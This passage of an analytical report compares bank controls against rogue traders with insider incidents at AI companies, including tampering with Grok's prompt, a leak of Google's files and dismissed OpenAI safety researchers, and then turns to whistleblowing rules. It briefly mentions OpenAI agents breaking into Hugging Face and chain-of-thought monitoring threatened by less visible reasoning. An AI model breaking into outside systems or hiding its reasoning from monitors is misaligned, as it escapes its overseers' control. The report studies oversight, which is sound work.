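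The board's report says that the head of the retail bank, Carrie Tolstedt, and her risk officer kept such information from directors. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, and her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017). *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (Bloxham, 2017) criticises the directors for largely passing over their own role. The directors, who were judging their own conduct, did concede that they should have demanded more detailed plans and pushed harder for a change of leadership.

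### Separate duties and compulsory leave

The oldest remedy is to stop traders from settling their own trades. Barings' internal auditors recommended this in August 1994, but managers did not act on it. Doing so might have saved the bank, because Leeson's losses were still a little over £200 million at the end of that year, when the group had about £350 million of capital. The other two cases show how separation can fail. Société Générale's inspectors found signs that a trading assistant from an independent department had helped Kerviel, but left the courts to decide whether he had. UBS's operations staff were formally independent but deferred to the traders.

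For an AI company, separation would mean that a researcher who starts a training run could not alter the records of what it did.

Many banks also require traders to take an unbroken period of leave. A trader who hides a position often has to keep adjusting the false records, and a colleague who takes over for two weeks may notice them. Kerviel's superior formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays four times, and accepted his explanation each time. Banks would therefore have to enforce leave by having the computer system switch off the trader's access, rather than relying on a sympathetic manager. Leave can also create gaps in supervision. In June 2010 UBS's auditors found that the bank had no effective procedure for handing over supervision when a supervisor was away.

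At AI companies, compulsory leave might expose an engineer who runs a disguised project for months and has to keep explaining its computing bill, but it would do little about someone who copies a model's weights in one evening, since she has nothing to maintain afterwards.

### Taking back the money

Besides withholding deferred pay, a bank can claw back money that an employee has already received. UBS did both after Adoboli's losses, taking more than £34 million from staff involved. Wells Fargo's board took more than $180 million from its senior leaders. The chief executive, John Stumpf, forfeited about $41 million of unvested equity, and the board decided to claw back another $28 million that the bank had paid him in March 2016.

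These cases show that a bank can take money back, which answers one doubt about deferred pay. They are poor evidence that the prospect of losing money deters misconduct. Stumpf and Tolstedt both had tens of millions of dollars at stake while the misconduct continued. They may have thought they would never lose the money, or feared that lower sales would hurt them more. The Wells Fargo board acted only after settlements with the authorities made the scandal public in September 2016. To learn whether deferral makes people more careful, a researcher would have to compare similar employees with different amounts at risk.

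Regulators' penalties can shrink considerably before they are paid. MLex's *US OCC fines three ex-Wells Fargo execs $18.5 million* (2025) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, fined the former risk officer of Wells Fargo's retail bank $10 million and two former audit executives a combined $8.5 million. Three months later the OCC settled with the auditors for $150,000. In November it settled with the risk officer for nothing, according to American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, although the regulator said that it had restricted her from working in banking. The three therefore owed less than 1% of the original fines, about nine years after the misconduct. Across all eleven of its Wells Fargo cases, however, the OCC collected more than $43 million.

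### Naming the person responsible

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime addresses the problem that Clarke described at Barings. Since March 2016, banks have had to state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business, which makes it harder for an executive to say that she thought somebody else was supervising a trader. Regulators must approve these managers and can penalise one who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in her area.

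The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, reviewed the regime in the Bank's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020). About 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. But Reid, in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, points out that the Authority surveyed only 120 firms, fewer than 10% of those it covered. A more serious weakness is that firms were telling their own regulator whether its rules worked. They also gave only their impressions of behaviour, and the survey did not measure misconduct before and after the change. The Financial Conduct Authority, which succeeded the FSA as the regulator of conduct, carried out an earlier review based mainly on interviews. It interviewed 45 people at 15 firms, according to Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* (2019).

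MoneyAge's *Only 34 FCA investigations made in four and a half years* reports that by September 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority had opened 34 investigations under the regime, closed 11 without action and imposed one fine. These figures are also hard to interpret, because they could mean that managers had become more careful or that they had little to fear. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* (2020) adds that the Prudential Regulation Authority sees the regime mainly as a tool for supervision, and that cases take a long time to bring.

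The regime reached banks in 2016, insurers in December 2018 and most other financial firms a year later. Researchers could have evaluated it better by comparing misconduct at firms already under the regime with misconduct at firms not yet under it, while allowing for the differences between banks and insurers. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025) proposed to reduce the burden on firms without weakening the regime's overall effect.

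### Learning from failures alone

Inquiries can reconstruct who knew what, and in what order, in far more detail than any statistical study. This is how we know that UBS sent warnings to the wrong supervisor. But investigators report only on banks where control failed, so their reports don't show how often control fails or how many other banks had the same weaknesses without coming to harm.

For example, all three traders worked in businesses that were reorganising or had recently changed managers. Such changes may be dangerous, but these three cases are weak evidence of it. If half of all trading desks go through a change of this kind in any given period, three randomly chosen desks would all have done so one time in eight. The missed warnings are weak evidence too. UBS's supervision system generated a large number of alerts, and an inquiry that starts from the fraud will pick out the few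 that mattered, whereas the supervisors had to find them among all the others.

Losses also determine which cases come to light. Kerviel had a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion at the end of 2007, and lost €6.4 billion on positions he took the following January. A trader who makes smaller unauthorised bets, wins and then stops may never appear in any report. The cases in inquiries therefore probably overstate how often unauthorised trading ends in disaster and understate how often it happens.

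Société Générale's inspectors searched the rest of the bank's trading businesses for Kerviel's techniques and for warning signs like his, such as untaken holidays and sudden growth in profits. They found no other fraud of the same type, but they did not report how many honest traders had shown the same signs, which would have indicated how useful each sign was. An AI company investigating an unsanctioned training run could find out how common its own warning signs were by examining a random sample of its other teams. If most of those teams also had an overstretched manager and a backlog of unanswered alerts, those conditions alone would not explain why one team broke the rules.

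## Cases from AI companies

The inquiries into Barings, Société Générale and UBS took months and drew on the banks' own records. The evidence on known cases of unsanctioned action at AI companies is thinner, and comes mostly from company statements, news reports and court filings. One of these cases involved an edit very like Ruth's.

### Two edits to Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok that answers questions on the social network X. In February 2025 an employee added a line to Grok's system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users can read Grok's prompts, and several of them noticed the line and complained. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, as saying that the employee thought the change would help and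 made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". xAI removed the line at once.

Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He was blaming a missing professional norm, which is plausible because newcomers know fewer of a company's unwritten rules. But his explanation also places blame on a competitor, which is convenient for xAI, and it doesn't explain why a new employee could change a live product alone.

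The employee may also have misread what colleagues wanted. The week before, Grok had told users that Musk and Trump deserved the death penalty. Babuschkin called that a "really terrible and bad failure", and xAI hurriedly fixed it. Someone who saw this could sincerely have thought that another fix for embarrassing answers would be welcome.

Babuschkin said the episode showed the system "working as it should". Publishing the prompt made detection very likely, but that didn't deter the employee, who apparently saw nothing to hide. Users found the line only after it had begun to affect Grok's answers.

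At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt again. Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI said the change violated its policies and whoever made it had bypassed its review process. The company reversed the change. It promised to add checks, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change.

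xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Engadget also notes that this was the second time in three months that xAI had attributed an embarrassing political answer to an unauthorised edit. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote sarcastically that he was sure xAI would soon give "a full and transparent explanation". He runs a rival company and offered no evidence of another cause. Still, outsiders had no way to check whether one person had acted alone, or why.

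The second edit is some evidence against blaming culture for the first. By May xAI had a review process for prompt changes, but a member of staff could get round it, so it relied largely on staff choosing to follow it. Enforcing the review in software would stop both a well-meaning newcomer and somebody with a political aim, without xAI needing to know which it was dealing with.

### Bets on company secrets

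In February 2026, WIRED reported that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information in prediction markets, including Polymarket, where people bet on future events such as a product's release date. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces part of the report. The employee had authority to access the information, but OpenAI's policies forbid staff to use confidential information for personal gain. The company investigated, and Fidji Simo, a senior executive, told staff about the dismissal in an internal message. OpenAI has not named the employee or described the trades.

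WIRED also cited an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which flagged 77 suspicious bets on OpenAI events from 60 accounts since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the correct outcome. Unusual Whales didn't attribute any of these bets to the dismissed employee. Some may have come from friends of staff, or from outsiders who guessed well. Unusual Whales also didn't say how many new accounts bet on the wrong outcome, which makes the 13 accounts less convincing as evidence of a leak.

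One of the flagged accounts made about $16,000 in November 2023 by betting that Altman would return after the board had removed him. For someone like Ruth, the invented employee who would lose $1.3 million if dismissed, that profit would be worth the risk only if the chance of detection were below about 1.2%. An employee who bets under a pseudonym might believe the chance is that low. Simo's message could therefore have deterred other staff, even with no increase in the penalty, by showing them that the company investigates such bets.

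### The Google files

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he used the access his job gave him to copy confidential files about the supercomputers' chips and software to a personal account without permission. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000.

During the same period, Ding was arranging another career. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, prosecutors said that Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, offered to make him its chief technology officer, and that in 2023 he founded his own company in China, Zhisuan. He didn't tell Google about either. While he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was in the office. The intern may not have known why, but a colleague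 who asked could have exposed Ding. Prosecutors said Google discovered the copying only after it learned that Ding had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The court record therefore supports private gain as a motive much better than recruitment by a foreign state.

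Ding is appealing his remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The US government has also imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

Ding's case fits the economists' prediction that dismissal does little to deter someone who expects to leave. The legal penalty was larger but came slowly. On 1 September 2026, more than three years after the last upload, Chhabria sentenced him to a day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the judge considered the usual range of zero to six months too lenient. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* says he must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. An engineer who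 thought his start-up might be worth many millions, and that he might never be caught, could have considered a penalty of that size an acceptable risk.

### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device hidden behind a television in an executive conference room. Associated Press' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that a criminal complaint accuses Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, of planting it. He had no authority to use the room. The device alone did not show who had put it there, but OpenAI then installed a camera in the room, which the FBI says recorded Alfozan checking behind the television.

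Federal agents arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no sign that he had improperly taken model weights, source code or customer data. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications.

Alfozan had more at stake than most employees in the studies described earlier. He earned $385,000 a year and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined in July 2025, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family urged him to come home and join an AI project there, and that he agreed but wouldn't leave until his stock vested. If the allegations are true, his deferred pay did not deter him, and it may even have prolonged the risk by giving him a reason to stay in a building where he could keep recording.

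His first request for bail showed another weakness of financial penalties, which is that someone else may cover the loss. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that his lawyers offered about $1 million, which they described as all his wealth, as security that he would stay for trial. But the Saudi consulate had offered to cover the full price of his bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked, "Is he risking anything?" and refused the request on 19 October. An employer that relies on unvested equity has the same problem if an outsider is willing to compensate an employee for losing it.

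None of this establishes that an outsider recruited him. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that the indictment of 27 October doesn't charge him with espionage or theft of trade secrets. His lawyers deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government. They describe him as an over-curious tinkerer who meant no harm, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian report based on the Financial Times.

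In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said that the former OpenAI engineer's computer held dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, many of which might include trade secrets (The Straits Times, *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says*, 2026). If they are right, the recording went unnoticed for weeks. But they also told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage or acted as a foreign agent.

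The next day Tse ordered the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. Neither his guilt nor his motive has been established yet.

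### A contractor's access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic feared hackers would misuse it. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had been using the model without Anthropic's permission. They got in partly through the access one member had as a worker at an Anthropic contractor, according to AFP's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026).

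The group first gained access on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) reports that the case came to light because a member told Bloomberg and supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group said it had avoided cybersecurity tasks to reduce the risk of detection. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems. The group also claimed to have used other unreleased Anthropic models, but the only evidence for this is its own statement, and people who boast to a reporter have a reason to exaggerate.

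The members seem to have been curious about new models rather than interested in money or sabotage. Curiosity is still a private motive, like revenge, and stronger career incentives might have outweighed it. But a contractor's worker usually has no shares in the AI company and no prospect of promotion there. If losing the contract job would cost him $20,000, his expected loss at the one-in-five chance of detection used for Ruth is $4,000, compared with her $260,000.

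The chain of command is also weaker, because he answers to a manager at another company, who may know little about the model. Anthropic could restore some of the pressure by making the contractor pay for breaches, but the contractor might then hide any it found, as the supervisors at Malmstrom did. For a model this sensitive, narrower access would probably protect Anthropic better than any penalty it could impose on people it doesn't employ.

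### Three dismissed safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information: safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. Unlike in the other cases, the main question here is whether the employees did anything unsanctioned.

All three had worked on supervising AI models by reading their chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Over the summer, researchers at several companies discussed new designs that would reason with less written text. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs. Balesni and colleagues then wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI.

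Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Meanwhile, METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI made Korbak its main technical contact for METR, and METR hired Greenblatt to help read the records. Korbak and Greenblatt exchanged messages on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, a private messaging app.

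On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI began a leak investigation within weeks. According to Balesni, investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in separate meetings at the same hour. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak.

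#### What each side says

OpenAI has explained the dismissals publicly only in general terms. In its statement of 9 October, printed in full by The Indian Express (2026), the company said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also mentioned a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything the researchers had described, but did not say what it was. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), for *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

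The researchers say they never received a written explanation for their dismissals. OpenAI told Korbak that he had dealt with a third party through "unsanctioned channels". He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that disappearing messages are a normal security precaution in Silicon Valley. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

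Wang says OpenAI accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to the mailbox for recruiting and ignored her request nearly a year earlier to remove it. She says she then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. If she is right, this is privilege creep, which the company could have prevented by acting on her request. OpenAI says it did not object to the access itself, which leaves unclear what it did object to.

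On 8 October the three published a four-page letter. They had addressed it to board members and OpenAI's safety committees, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. In the letter they deny leaking to The Information and say they acted "within the working norms of the time", as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They add that they had discussed their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. In a post quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

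#### Weighing the accounts

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi says that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, partly because staff had accused OpenAI of similar treatment before. He also accepts that a company can have sound legal and ethical reasons for not publishing its evidence against former employees, so OpenAI's silence doesn't show which side is right.

The researchers' criticism of AI development is weak evidence about why they lost their jobs. All three had spoken out in September. Balesni had written that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone, and Korbak that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Wang had also signed a petition asking the US government to slow AI development, along with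 1,385 other people, many of whom presumably still have their jobs. So OpenAI seems to have tolerated considerable open dissent. But unlike most signatories, these three were also central to the investigation of Hugging Face and to the campaign for readable reasoning.

Their roles could also have made them look guilty even if they were innocent. Any leak investigation will start with employees who talk to outsiders, and OpenAI had assigned Korbak to do that. The disappearing messages are weak evidence without knowing how many other employees use them. The warning signs at Société Générale had the same problem.

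#### Rules on talking to evaluators

OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers asked it to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations so that "no one has to guess". Both could be right, because a policy can clearly forbid staff to disclose secrets and still leave them unsure which conversations count as disclosure.

Suppose Ruth's company lets her discuss a specific safety proposal with a named outside researcher. The company may not have specified whether she can use her own phone, whether she must keep the messages, or how much she can say when he asks why the proposal is urgent. These questions were harder with Greenblatt because he was both an authorised investigator of the Hugging Face incident and an outside advocate on model design. A message to him might have been proper on one subject and forbidden on the other.

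Anthropic has since published a more specific rule. In October it gave METR staff access similar to that of employees and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, including model architectures. An Anthropic researcher therefore knows she shouldn't discuss a new architecture with METR, even if she thinks it dangerous. This protects her from an accidental breach, but it also keeps the evaluators away from the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak most.

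Unclear rules probably contributed to the dispute over Signal and METR. They can't explain all of it, because OpenAI alleges other violations that it has not described, and no guideline on evaluators would have covered an executive's mailbox. The uncertainty about channels hardly matters if the company has evidence of a deliberate leak. Without such evidence, it may have dismissed people for following practices that their managers had accepted.

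Either way, the dismissals make contact with evaluators look riskier to everyone else. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties, although he has an interest in saying so. Such fear would be consistent with the economic models. Ruth gains nothing personally by telling an evaluator about a flaw in her company's tests. If she thinks there is a 1% chance that she will lose her job and shares over the conversation, and they are worth $1.3 million to her, its expected cost is $13,000. A rule that clearly permitted the conversation would remove most of that cost.

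The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. In October, OpenAI disclosed that it had run a trial with assessors from METR and Redwood on site, though METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. Employees still need to know what they may tell the assessors and whether the company will support them afterwards.

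### Seven incidents

These seven incidents, from four companies, are too few to compare one control with another. Three took place at OpenAI, which may attract more reporters or investigate more thoroughly than the others, so the count doesn't show that its staff break rules more often. No case involves an employee releasing model weights or starting an unapproved training run, perhaps because the controls prevented such acts or because nobody noticed them.

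The employer is often the main source for these cases. xAI is the only source on the employee who edited Grok in February 2025, and OpenAI is the only source on the dismissed trader. A company has reasons to blame a breach on one person rather than on its own pressure or poor supervision, as Wells Fargo's managers did for years. The dismissed researchers also have reasons to describe their conduct favourably. Only the Google case has reached a verdict, and a judge has already overturned half of it.

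No company has published a count of staff who considered an unsanctioned act and decided against it, so the known cases don't show how often controls work. If a company knows of one theft, its controls may have stopped one of two tempted employees, or 49 of 50. An anonymous survey could provide a rough count if staff trusted the company not to trace their answers.

The table sorts the incidents by apparent motive. The entries for Alfozan and the three researchers depend on disputed facts.

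| Motive | Case | Control that failed | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meant shortcut, according to xAI | Grok edit, February 2025 | Norm of asking a colleague first | Whether unfamiliar culture was the cause |
| Unknown | Grok edit, May 2025 | Review of prompt changes | Who made the edit, and why |
| Private gain | OpenAI employee's bets, reported February 2026 | Threat of dismissal | Size of the bets, and whether other staff did the same |
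| Private gain; intent to help the Chinese government not proved | Ding's copying of Google files, 2022–23 | Threat of dismissal, monitoring of file transfers, disclosure of outside jobs | Appeal against the trade-secret convictions |
| Curiosity, apparently | Forum's use of Mythos, April 2026 | Supervision of contractors' access | Whether the group used other models |
| Curiosity, according to his lawyers; prosecutors point to Saudi contacts | Alfozan, charged October 2026 | If the charge is true, deferred pay and control of access to the room | Whether he did it, and for whom |
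| Conscience, if the researchers' account is right | Three OpenAI dismissals, October 2026 | Clear rules on outside contact, or, if OpenAI is right, the norm of confidentiality | Whether they broke any rule, and why OpenAI dismissed them |

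## Reporting, refusal and protected disclosure

Controls that discourage employees from acting without approval can also discourage them from refusing a dangerous order or telling anyone about it. People who worry about AI disagree about which effect matters more.

One side wants strict discipline because an engineer who leaks a training method or a model's weights may put them in the hands of a hostile government, and the leak can't be undone. This side also argues that an engineer who acts on her conscience is accountable to nobody until afterwards, while executives answer to a board and the courts. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting who may use a company's most advanced internal systems and setting up two bodies to oversee that use. According to The Information, AI companies have also lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing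 that these could expose trade secrets.

Others see staff as a check on leaders. In a 2024 letter, a group of current and former AI employees described themselves as "among the few people who can hold [companies] accountable to the public". *Call on AI Companies* (2025) quotes the letter in support of a campaign by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that advises AI insiders. New models run inside the company first, where customers and regulators can't see them. Staff are then the only witnesses, and they have a strong reason to keep quiet if leaders can dismiss anyone who objects.

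A person can favour both tight control of model weights and wide freedom to report dangers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which also warns that a company could accumulate power undetected. Reporting a danger differs from acting on it, because an engineer who tells a regulator leaves the decision to somebody else. If she is wrong, an investigator loses some time, whereas nobody can take back a model design that she gives to a newspaper. People still disagree about whether those who receive the reports are independent and competent enough for that role.

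### Exit, voice and leaks

The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), asked what people do when an organisation they belong to gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes them stay longer and try complaining first. Leaders take a complaint more seriously if the person could leave, but if leaving is very easy, those who care most may leave first, and leaders then stop hearing their complaints.

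A leak is also a form of voice, but the employee speaks to outsiders without permission. Whether she leaks depends partly on her other options. Suppose Ruth thinks the approved medicine instructions are dangerous. Getting them corrected is worth $200,000 to her, but losing her job and shares would cost her $1.3 million. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

| Company's arrangements | Value to Ruth of leaking | Value to Ruth of reporting internally | What she does |
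|---|---|---|---|
| Weak channel, few leak investigations | +$35,000 (50% chance of a correction, 5% of dismissal) | −$6,000 (10% and 2%) | Leaks |
| Weak channel, many leak investigations | −$160,000 (50% and 20%) | −$6,000 (10% and 2%) | Says nothing |
| Good channel, few leak investigations | +$35,000 (50% and 5%) | +$67,000 (40% and 1%) | Reports internally |

The company has no leak in either the second or the third case, and its leaders may be equally pleased with both, but they hear about the medicines only in the third.

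Employees who leak have often tried internal channels first. James Ball, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, writes in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* that almost all of them had complained informally and then tried an official channel before they approached the press. *Call on AI Companies* cites a similar figure from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): three-quarters of the people the agency rewarded for information about financial misconduct had first tried to solve the problem inside their organisation. Both observations cover only people who went outside, so they can't show how many leaks a good channel prevents. They suggest that a bad channel only delays the leak. A bad channel also gives employees a reason to skip it, since anyone who has complained internally will be an obvious suspect when the same story appears in a newspaper.

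### Evidence on channels and retaliation

The largest study of internal channels supports their use, though it doesn't measure leaks. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, uses more than a million reports that employees of listed American companies made through one provider's hotlines. Companies with more reports later had fewer serious lawsuits and paid less to settle them. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and 20% lower settlements over the next three years.

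A busy hotline is therefore not a sign of a bad company. But companies whose staff trust the hotline may also have more careful managers, who would have kept those companies out of court even without a hotline. Most hotline reports concern matters such as harassment or expenses, which a compliance officer can judge more easily than a model's behaviour.

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82% of the cases where the employee who reported the fraud was named, that employee claimed to have been dismissed, pushed into resigning or stripped of responsibilities. Employees who kept their jobs may have been less likely to give their names, which would inflate this figure.

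Rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. In health care, where an employee who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41% of the frauds to light, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole gap, because health care differs in other ways, such as having many clerks who see the false bills. A dangerous decision at an AI company may also not lead to any recovered money from which to pay a reward.

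AIWI warns AI staff that reporting internally can be riskier than reporting externally, and cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. That figure alone doesn't show that internal reporting is riskier. If 90% of employees who report do so only internally, they would make up 90% of retaliation cases even if both routes were equally risky. The legal part of the warning is sounder. As AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains, the Supreme Court has held that people who report to their employer but not to the SEC are not protected by one of the main federal laws against retaliation.

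Very little is known about whether AI company staff trust their companies' reporting channels. AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders suggest that many neither know nor trust them. One interviewee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". But *Call on AI Companies* does not include the number of interviewees, and those who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be warier than their colleagues. In 2026 AIWI and Coventry University began an anonymous survey of staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about what stops them from speaking up and how companies assess their concerns. People choose whether to answer and needn't name their employer, so the survey will be better at identifying common worries than at measuring how common they are.

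### What the companies offer

OpenAI was the first large developer to publish its whistleblowing policy, in October 2024. The current version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), lets staff report misconduct to their manager, the compliance, legal or personnel teams, security investigators or an anonymous line. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, and tells staff they may go to outside authorities, including Congress, without warning the company first. The policy also lists media leaks and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct.

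Safety concerns follow a separate route. The compliance team consults experts and may pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. This process, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation, aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. The reviewers therefore check mainly whether a decision was sanctioned. If Ruth complained that the medicine instructions were dangerous, and the reviewers found that the policy lead had read the evidence and approved them, they could close the case without deciding who was right.

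This is defensible, because a compliance officer who overruled experts on every disputed question would become the real decision-maker. But it offers little to an employee whose complaint is about the decision-maker's judgement. AIWI found that the policy provides no appeal and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders, and doesn't establish that its promises against retaliation are legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require. AIWI still considered it the most comprehensive policy any frontier developer had published.

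Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). By late January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their whistleblowing policies. At the time of AIWI's 2025 campaign, none of the companies had published figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to them. Without such figures, an employee has to judge her company's reporting channel by what she hears about colleagues who used it.

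### What the law protects

California's SB 53 created the first American whistleblower protections written for AI. Its main provision protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, she is protected if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. She may tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. The list does not include newspapers or outside researchers. The developer may not make her sign a contract that prevents these disclosures.

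The definition of catastrophic risk covers only dangers that involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The danger must also arise because a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. Ruth's medicine instructions fit none of these three categories, however many patients they harmed. Another part of the Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior, so she would have to identify a law that the instructions break.

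That general rule also makes a company's safety framework more important. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee can therefore report a breach to the authorities. Vague wording in a framework thus limits both the company's legal exposure and what its staff can safely report.

Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those a report accuses. An employee dismissed after making a protected report must first show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order the company to suspend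 the retaliation while the case continues.

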